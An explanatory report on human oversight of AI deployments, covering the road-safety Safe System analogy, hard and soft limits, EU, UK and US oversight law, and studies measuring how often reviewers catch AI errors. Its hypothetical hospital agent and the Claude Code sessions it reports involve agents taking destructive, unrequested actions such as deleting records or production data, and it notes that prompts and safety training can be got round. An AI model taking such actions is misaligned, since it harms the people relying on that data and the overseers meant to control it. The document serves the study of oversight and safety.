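# Designing AI deployments so that predictable human lapses cannot cause serious harm

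## The basic ideas: reviewers, limits and the Safe System

Organisations that let an AI system act or decide usually have a reviewer, a person who approves, corrects or can overrule what the system produces. This check depends on the reviewer's attention, which lapses in predictable circumstances, such as at the end of a shift or on the fiftieth similar case. Road-safety engineers faced a similar problem with drivers. In the 1990s, first in Sweden and the Netherlands, they began to plan roads on the assumption that drivers will make mistakes, and to focus on preventing those mistakes from killing or maiming anyone. This is called the Safe System approach. Its equivalent for AI is a deployment in which a reviewer's ordinary mistakes cannot cause serious harm.

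Suppose a hospital administrator is working late through requests from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. The agent is clearing duplicate patient records. Its sixtieth request looks like the previous fifty-nine and the administrator clicks "approve", but this one also deletes the originals. If the agent's account can permanently erase both records and backups, the hospital loses allergy lists and medication histories that it cannot rebuild before patients need them. Now suppose the account can only move records to a holding area for thirty days, and the backups sit under another account that the agent cannot reach. The administrator, just as tired, approves the same request, but someone notices the next morning and restores the records.

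That click is a lapse, meaning a foreseeable failure of attention, memory or judgement by someone doing the job in good faith, which rules out sabotage. Psychologists often use the word only for failures of memory, but a designer needs the wider sense because a misjudged case can do as much damage as a forgotten step. Serious harm means death, serious injury, or a loss of liberty, income, home or essential data that nobody can put right in time. The deletion is still wrong, but the holding area gives the hospital a month to undo it, which can keep it from becoming serious harm.

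### Human oversight and its three forms

In law and in general use, human oversight means people monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS gives most weight to real-time oversight, when the person can still act before an output takes effect.

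In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use "control" and "oversight" and found the usage muddled. They propose "control" for whatever prevents failures before or during operation, and "oversight" mostly for governance and review after the event. In their terms, the hospital administrator's task was control. The distinction is useful, but regulators and most practical guidance use "oversight" for both, so the broad sense is hard to avoid.

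Oversight usually takes one of three forms, still known by the names the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI gave them. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the law firm Kramer Levin, describes them as different degrees of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human in command, people set the goals, decide whether to use the system at all, and review the results.

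Each form depends on a different human ability, so each fails in a different way. Three of the cases the EDPS collects fit the three forms fairly well.

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had to approve each decision and had the final say on custody or rehabilitation. In practice, they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS reads this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. That may be right, but frequent agreement alone is weak evidence, because officers should often agree with a tool that is usually correct. Settling the matter would require knowing the officers' catch rate, which is the share of a system's errors that reviewers stop before they take effect.

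Monitoring is harder because a person must notice a rare event after long stretches when nothing happens. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A driver in that position has perhaps a few seconds to see the truck, realise that the car has not detected it, and brake.

In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so even close attention from its members could not have helped.

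The EDPS concludes from cases like these that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, goes further and treats a need for frequent human intervention as a sign of faulty design. Under the checklist, if a system avoids harm only because people keep stepping in, the institution should deal with the underlying risk before putting it into production. The EDPS still asks for plenty of oversight, including training, workload quotas and measured error detection, but not as a substitute for a sound system.

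### Hard limits and soft limits

If review cannot provide all the protection, some must come from limits on the system itself. There are two kinds of limit, and people often confuse them because both can appear on a list of "safeguards".

A soft limit is a warning or prompt that the person at the screen can dismiss, such as "This will delete 40,000 records. Continue?" It helps a reviewer who reads it. A hard limit is a technically enforced bound on what an AI system can do, which neither the system nor an inattentive reviewer can waive in the moment. The hospital's holding area is a hard limit because the agent has no command for permanent deletion, so the tired administrator is never asked to approve one. Manheim and Homewood describe a similar approach, in which people define strict limits for an automated system in advance and a program enforces them. Engineers do this routinely in narrow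 applications, and Manheim and Homewood give the example of the fuel-injection pump, which works far too fast for anyone to supervise.

A hard limit, unlike a reviewer, still holds when the model and the reviewer are both wrong at once. An instruction in the model's prompt never to delete originals is not a hard limit, because it depends on the model following it. Neither is safety training, for the same reason. Manheim and Homewood count both as forms of control, but note that a user may get round them by changing the prompt or training the model further. Such measures can usefully reduce the number of wrong actions, but they do not limit what a wrong action can do. Adding a second approver does not create a hard limit either, since both approvers may be tired and make mistakes. A hard limit need not be permanent. A company can raise the cap on what its purchasing agent may spend, provided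 that somebody has to do so deliberately and away from the approval screen.

Manheim and Homewood themselves raise a serious objection to relying on hard limits. For programmed limits to suffice without human oversight, the designer needs a formal description of the relevant systems and of every scenario in which the limits must apply. Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible to design such controls with present methods when the context shifts or the system's scope is open-ended. This seems right for a limit meant to rule out every kind of failure in a general-purpose agent, but the objection is much weaker against a limit with a narrow purpose. A designer can impose a daily spending cap on a purchasing agent without knowing all the ways the agent could go wrong, as long as the payment system refuses any transaction that would exceed the cap. The cap protects only against overspending,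 and the objection still applies to a designer who relies on it for general protection.

### The Safe System

Road safety reached a similar position gradually. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, traces the history in its 2016 report *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries*. In the 1950s and 1960s, high-income countries mostly assumed that the task was to correct road users' errors, and they relied heavily on driver education. In 1970 William Haddon, the first head of the US road-safety agency, drew attention to the physical energy that causes injuries and to ways of keeping it from reaching the body. Speed limits, compulsory seat belts and better roads followed, and deaths fell considerably before progress slowed.

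Sweden's shift came in a meeting on 26 January 1995. Claes Tingvall had just become director of traffic safety at the national road administration, and the new infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, asked how many road deaths Sweden should have as its long-term target. In *Vision Zero*, a 2023 memoir that he says is not objective, Tingvall recalls answering "Zero!" to a silent room. He had compared roads with workplaces, where an employer may not trade a worker's life for efficiency, and Uusmann, who had a background in workplace safety, liked the answer. That evening the head of the administration told him that a safety director who talked about zero would probably not last long.

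In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a road traffic safety bill based on Vision Zero, the policy that eventually nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. Zero describes the finished system, and planners work back from it. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) stress in *Vision Zero* that it is not a target for a certain date. The Netherlands developed a similar policy, Sustainable Safety, in the same decade, and the Safe System approach grew out of the two.

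The International Transport Forum's *The Safe System Approach in Action* (2022) sets out four guiding principles, which in shortened form are these:

1. People make mistakes that can lead to crashes, and the transport system has to accommodate them.
2. The human body can tolerate only a limited, known amount of crash force, so the forces in a collision must stay below the level that kills or seriously injures.
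3. Individuals must take care and obey traffic law, but they share responsibility with those who design, build and manage roads and vehicles, and with those who provide care after a crash.
4. All parts of the system need strengthening together, so that road users still have protection when one part fails.

The fourth principle draws heavily on the psychologist James Reason, who compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

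Aarts (2023), in *Safe System Approach*, points out that the older approach and the Safe System both start from the observation that human failure plays a part in nearly all crashes. The older approach responds by trying to produce better drivers through education, training and enforcement. The Safe System keeps those tools but puts most of its effort into roads and vehicles, so that the outcome depends less on what any one driver does. The International Transport Forum accordingly criticises the familiar claim that driver error causes 90% of road deaths. The driver's error is at best the last failure in a chain, and too much attention to it draws effort away from the earlier ones.

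Urging people to follow the rules has limited effect because many serious crashes are caused by people who already mean to follow them. The International Transport Forum reports that, in data from some of the pioneering countries, deliberate violations and risk-taking cause about 30% of serious crashes. Most of the rest come from simple errors of perception or judgement by people who otherwise follow the rules. These errors are lapses in the sense given above.

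The Safe System also changed the aim of policy from preventing crashes to preventing deaths and serious injuries, even if some minor crashes still happen. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe intersection may even have more accidents than a less safe one. In 1995, Tingvall and his colleagues proposed measures that included seat-belt reminders, a soft limit that a driver can ignore, and alcohol interlocks, a hard limit that stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

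Adopting the name doesn't guarantee any of this. Aarts notes that some governments have adopted "Vision Zero" mainly as a slogan and kept appealing to road users to behave.

### A sum for comparing designs

The difference between preventing errors and preventing harm becomes easier to handle with a little arithmetic. For any AI deployment over a given period:

serious harms = actions × share wrong × share missed by reviewers × share of missed errors that end in serious harm

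A system that performs 100,000 actions a year and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes 100 errors a year. If reviewers catch half of them, 50 take effect, and if 1 in 10 of those is serious, the result is 5 serious harms. If reviewers catch 90%, only 10 errors take effect, and 1 causes serious harm. Adding a limit that keeps any missed error from being serious reduces the number of serious harms to zero, whatever the catch rate.

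Few real limits are that complete. If a limit blocked nine in ten serious outcomes and reviewers still caught half, there would be 0.5 serious harms a year, or one every two years. That is still fewer than with the 90% catch rate, and it does not depend on reviewers being at their best.

A limit that holds for each action holds at any volume, but reviewers have to catch a larger share of errors as volume grows to keep serious harms from increasing. At a million actions a year and the original rates, the 5 serious harms become 50. To get back to 5 by review alone, reviewers would have to catch 95% of errors instead of half, while checking ten times as many actions.

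The sum is a planning tool with three limitations that can make it misleading. First, the factors affect one another. More actions per reviewer will tend to lower the catch rate, for example. Second, the last factor concerns the errors that reviewers miss, which may be more or less serious than the ones they catch, so nobody should estimate it from the caught errors. Third, the result is an average. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so 5 harms a year may mean four years with none and then 25 at once. A single command that can affect a thousand people should count as a thousand actions.

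In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) similarly express the expected harm of an autonomous action as the product of the probability of failure, the value exposed, the system's authority to act, and how far the failure spreads before anyone catches it. They call this a conceptual model, not a calibrated law, and the same caution applies here. They use it to argue that an organisation can cut expected harm substantially without changing the probability of failure, by narrowing what the system may do and adding points at which someone or something observes it. Their model has no separate term for what reviewers miss, which is the term that most needs to be measured in a deployment that relies on reviewers.

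Review acts on the third factor, the share missed. Limits act mainly on the fourth, though a cap on how many actions a system may take also cuts the first. Most deployments need both, because each can deal with problems the other leaves. In the worked example, the limit prevents every serious harm, but 50 wrong actions still get through each year and somebody has to find and repair them. Without review, there would be 100. Some harms, however, are inseparable from the action. If an AI system recommends keeping a person in custody and an official agrees, the person loses their liberty, and no holding area reduces that harm. The organisation can either bar the system from making that recommendation or depend on the reviewer and find out how many errors the reviewer catches.

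## What the law asks of human reviewers

Lawmakers mostly rely on human reviewers. The EU, the UK and the US federal government all expect people to supervise AI systems that affect rights or safety. Their rules describe in some detail who those people should be and what powers they need, but contain much less about how many errors they must catch.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the most detailed rules on human oversight. It divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, including education, recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux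 and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The rules probably would not cover the agent that cleared duplicate hospital records in the earlier example, although it could do serious harm.

### Article 14: what a reviewer must be able to do

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

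1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

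The law requires that reviewers be able to override a wrong output, but a reviewer who can do so may still approve it. The stop function is the hardest to design for, because engineers must work out what a safe state is. Payment software can halt between transactions, but a car can't just switch itself off on a motorway. Somebody also has to press the stop button in time, and the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash did not brake in time.

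Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can lead to someone being detained, so the exception can remove the second check where an error would do the most damage. Police are still bound by a weaker rule in Article 26, which bars them from taking a decision that harms a person's legal position solely because a system identified that person in recorded footage.

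### Article 26: what the deployer must provide

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. People have a right to know when a deployer uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them.

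"Necessary support" is a broad term that could include enough time for each case. But the Article sets no maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A deployer could assign 400 cases a day to a well-trained official with full authority to overrule the system, and a regulator would have to argue that the official lacked the necessary support. The EDPS checklist is more specific, with a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work.

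### Article 9: design comes before oversight

The Act requires other safeguards besides human review. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. One of those requirements is risk management, and the European Commission's *Article 9* sets the order of measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

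A provider of software that recommends drug doses should first ask whether it can make the software incapable of recommending more than the maximum safe dose for a patient's weight. If a few patients need more than that, the software could withhold the higher dose until a pharmacist has calculated it separately. A warning in the manual that recommendations for infants are unreliable should come last. A provider that offers only the manual and a doctor's approval has not followed this order.

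Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Since Article 14 names automation bias, a provider would struggle to argue that an inattentive reviewer was unforeseeable. The law therefore seems to require the provider to plan for the reviewer's lapses as well as the system's errors.

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't set an acceptable level. An earlier version of the Act would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, which is stricter than the final standard of as far as technically feasible through design. Article 9 also binds only providers, while deployers control many of the most useful limits, such as what an agent's account may delete or spend. A provider can partly make up for this by writing the limits into the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow.

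### Later dates and an unfinished standard

None of these three Articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Machinery is handled separately, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

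The high-risk rules apply to a system lawfully sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Later copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged 2027 recruitment tool for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

The regulation's notes date Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the June vote. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but this looks like a mistake. The signed text is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

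One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements, were late. A system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament timeline.

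The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, released it on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The DIN table of contents includes clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on technical prevention of unreviewed outputs in remote biometric identification. The last of these would stop anyone from acting on a match without the two-person check, although both reviewers could still confirm the same false match. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has meanwhile issued practical recommendations,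 which it plans to update as the standards develop.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view, and contest the decision.

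The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that most AI deployments probably involve a person at some stage and so fall outside these protections, even if nobody knows what that person contributes. The title refers to advertising a "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and lenders made the final decision on each loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even when the person at the lender has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could fully meet the AI Act's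 oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid accountability by having a person approve decisions without real review, but it does not specify when reliance on a score becomes too strong. A lender may almost always follow the score without deferring to it, just as the Durham officers' agreement with their risk tool did not prove automation bias.

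### The UK and the United States

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also relaxed the old prohibition on significant decisions of this kind, which now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, organisations must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An organisation that can show meaningful human involvement avoids these duties altogether.

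Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed human review of AI systems in a report of 14 September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee's position is that merely having a person in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. The committee recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. These proposals to the government do not change what UK law requires.

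In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of AI but not private companies'. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, ensure suitable human oversight and offer affected people human review or appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices in particular cases. The memorandum also calls, where practicable, for a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. This is closer to a hard limit than anything in Article 14, because a fail-safe can work without anyone noticing the error.

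### The case for requiring a person

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three reasons in the literature for requiring human reviewers: people can correct errors and bias, answer for a decision, and bring empathy and context to it. The paper acknowledges that reviewers may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. It still regards the extra safeguard as preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view, and gives the Act some credit for requiring AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus has since weakened that duty, so providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

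Error correction depends directly on the share of errors that reviewers catch, but the other reasons for human review depend on it much less. One is accountability. An AI system cannot be liable for what it does, but a named official can be made to explain a refusal. Another is dignity, because a person who may lose a job or a benefit has a fair claim to put their case to someone who can understand it. A right to contest a decision also has no real value unless a reviewer has the power to change it.

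People who write rules also cannot foresee every case. Corrêa and colleagues describe a student whose marks keep falling. A teacher who talks to the student may discover an undiagnosed learning disability, or that the student is looking after siblings, and can extend a deadline or arrange support. A grading system cannot account for these circumstances if nobody has recorded them.

These are good reasons to keep people involved even where they catch few errors, but they don't justify relying on those people to prevent serious harm. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, which Crick cites, Ben Green found that the policies often assume abilities people do not reliably have. He warned that the policies can give false reassurance about flawed systems.

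Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of removing human reviewers. Centrelink, the welfare agency, had long checked the earnings that benefit recipients reported against tax records. When the figures differed, staff investigated and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015 the government began to automate this work and removed most of the human checking. The new system could spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treat the average as actual earnings unless the person proved otherwise. If someone spent half the year on benefits and then earned A$26,000 in the other half, the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no earnings, and would then raise a debt.

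Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing debts under the scheme.

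Robodebt ran on simple arithmetic, not AI, and its basic fault was the averaging rule. A reviewer who had to apply that rule would have approved the same false debts. The earlier staff protected people because they could look for better evidence and drop a case. Robodebt supports requiring reviewers to have information and authority, but it supports Article 9's order of measures at least as strongly. A system that could not issue a debt without evidence of fortnightly earnings would not have sent out the false debts from averaging, even if no one was checking.

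### Awareness of a bias is not protection from it

The hospital administrator could explain automation bias perfectly and still approve the sixtieth request. Laux and Ruschemeier find this weakness in Article 14, which requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, although the purpose must be to reduce it. Some measures that reduce the bias, such as a lighter workload, need not raise awareness of it.

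The duty also falls only on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. Research links automation bias to the design of the screen, but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and the social environment, most of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only tell reviewers that the bias exists. They argue that, because Article 14 demands effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias, and that Article 26 should extend the duty to deployers for the causes they control. Their reading is plausible, but no court can rule on it until the provisions apply.

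Constantly warning reviewers about the system to counter automation bias may lead them to reject correct outputs. People already tend to distrust algorithms in some settings, even when the algorithms are more accurate. An organisation that counted only missed errors would not notice these rejections.

Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval rarely proves that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. In some fields, people also disagree about which outputs are wrong. In one of their examples, a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, yet a reviewer at the deployer may still judge the selection fair. Whether that reviewer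 missed an error depends on which standard of fairness applies.

Automation bias can affect whether Article 14 applies at all. Providers judge for themselves whether an Annex III system is exempt from high-risk status. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can undermine that review. The gap is limited because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk.

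### Does any of these laws require a measured catch rate?

None of these laws expressly requires anyone to measure how often reviewers catch a system's errors, and none sets a minimum rate. The AI Act comes closest. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The tests must also ensure that the system meets the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including effective oversight under Article 14. One can therefore argue that a provider must test whether people using the system catch its errors. But a provider could reply that it tested the model's accuracy and confirmed that the override button works, and the wording does not clearly rule that out. Even a provider that measured a catch rate before sale would be measuring its own test users, not the deployer's staff during ordinary work.

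The US memorandum requires agencies to test and monitor the AI but sets no numerical standard for the people overseeing it. The test under GDPR Article 22 and the UK Act is whether a person's involvement was real, and a court can decide that without knowing how many errors the person caught.

The explicit request to measure reviewers' error detection rate comes from voluntary guidance, a checklist that the EDPS says is not a formal compliance tool. The checklist gives this rate and how often reviewers override the system as examples of performance indicators for oversight. It also recommends regularly inserting artificial anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, where this is possible without affecting individuals or the operators' work.

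Regulators may yet ask for more. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show what a reviewer caught, since a checklist can establish only that the reviewer had training and a stop button. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias could be the "gold standard", though they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will impose the cost on every high-risk system. The draft standard has a clause on such testing, which suggests that the standards bodies may require at least some of it.

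A deployer does not have to wait for them. If it has to show that its oversight is effective under Article 14, or that human involvement is meaningful under UK law, a measured catch rate will be better evidence than a training certificate.

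## How to measure what reviewers catch

To measure its catch rate, an organisation has to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases and count how many its reviewers stop. Ordinary records are not enough, because they show the errors that reviewers stopped but not the ones they missed. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the result of such a test, in which people who approve an AI agent's commands stopped fewer than one in seven of the seeded errors.

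### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that compared two modes of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve actions such as running a command. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action instead and is designed to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

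Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

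The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each dangerous command appeared, so part of the drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts rather than the effect of the prompts themselves.

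Testers caught few of the commands that auto mode's classifier missed. Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and testers blocked only 6 of them, or about 5%. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have blocked about 16. Auto mode, by contrast, blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

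Usage data from Claude Code are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That is plausible, but the rate could also be high because most commands are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan simply because they would like a different one.

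Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

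The 13.6% figure may not hold for human reviewers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that having a stake in the task matters a good deal. Of the nine studies it lists as finding automation bias, five used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. A developer guarding a live customer database would probably stop more than one in seven dangerous commands, but the trial can't show how many more.

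Auto mode is a second reviewer, not a hard limit. It doesn't tire, but it still has to judge each action and sometimes gets it wrong. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If the agent's account can erase a database and its backups, one such command is enough to destroy both. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which leaves the most dangerous decisions to human review, the kind of check that did worse in Anthropic's own trial. However, a developer who sees one such request a week may read it more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.

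### Why catch rates fall

Doubts about reviewers are older than AI agents, as Green's 2022 review of oversight policies shows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say the reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and do their own job at the same time, and that long use of automation weakens the skills needed to do this. Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

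*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports evidence of automation bias from a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to look at the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice, but it does show that trained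 doctors often failed to make up for the flawed advice themselves.

The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people miss more targets the longer they watch for them, which they call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, describes an early experiment in which responses slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. The reason for the decline is less clear, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses evidence that people often see as well as before but want more proof before they raise an alarm. Time on task and lack of sleep may also have different effects. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searching for undersea threats with a machine's help still found about 80% of them as their hours awake increased. The researchers did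 not test tired people without the machine, so they could not tell whether it was responsible. For approval prompts, the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is more direct evidence, though the caveat about timing still applies.

Rare errors are hard to catch, even for someone who is fresh and paying attention. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. If an AI system gets 1 action in 1,000 wrong, its errors are a hundred times rarer than the cancerous images were at 10%.

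Majority votes didn't solve the problem. If each person has a chance *p* of catching an error, a majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For the students, *p* was 0.489, which gives 0.484, slightly worse than one student alone, because voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Epping and colleagues saw this in their data too, as misses at 10% became more frequent as the groups grew.

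Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to judge the work, although the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. When working without AI, these doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients differed between the two periods, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

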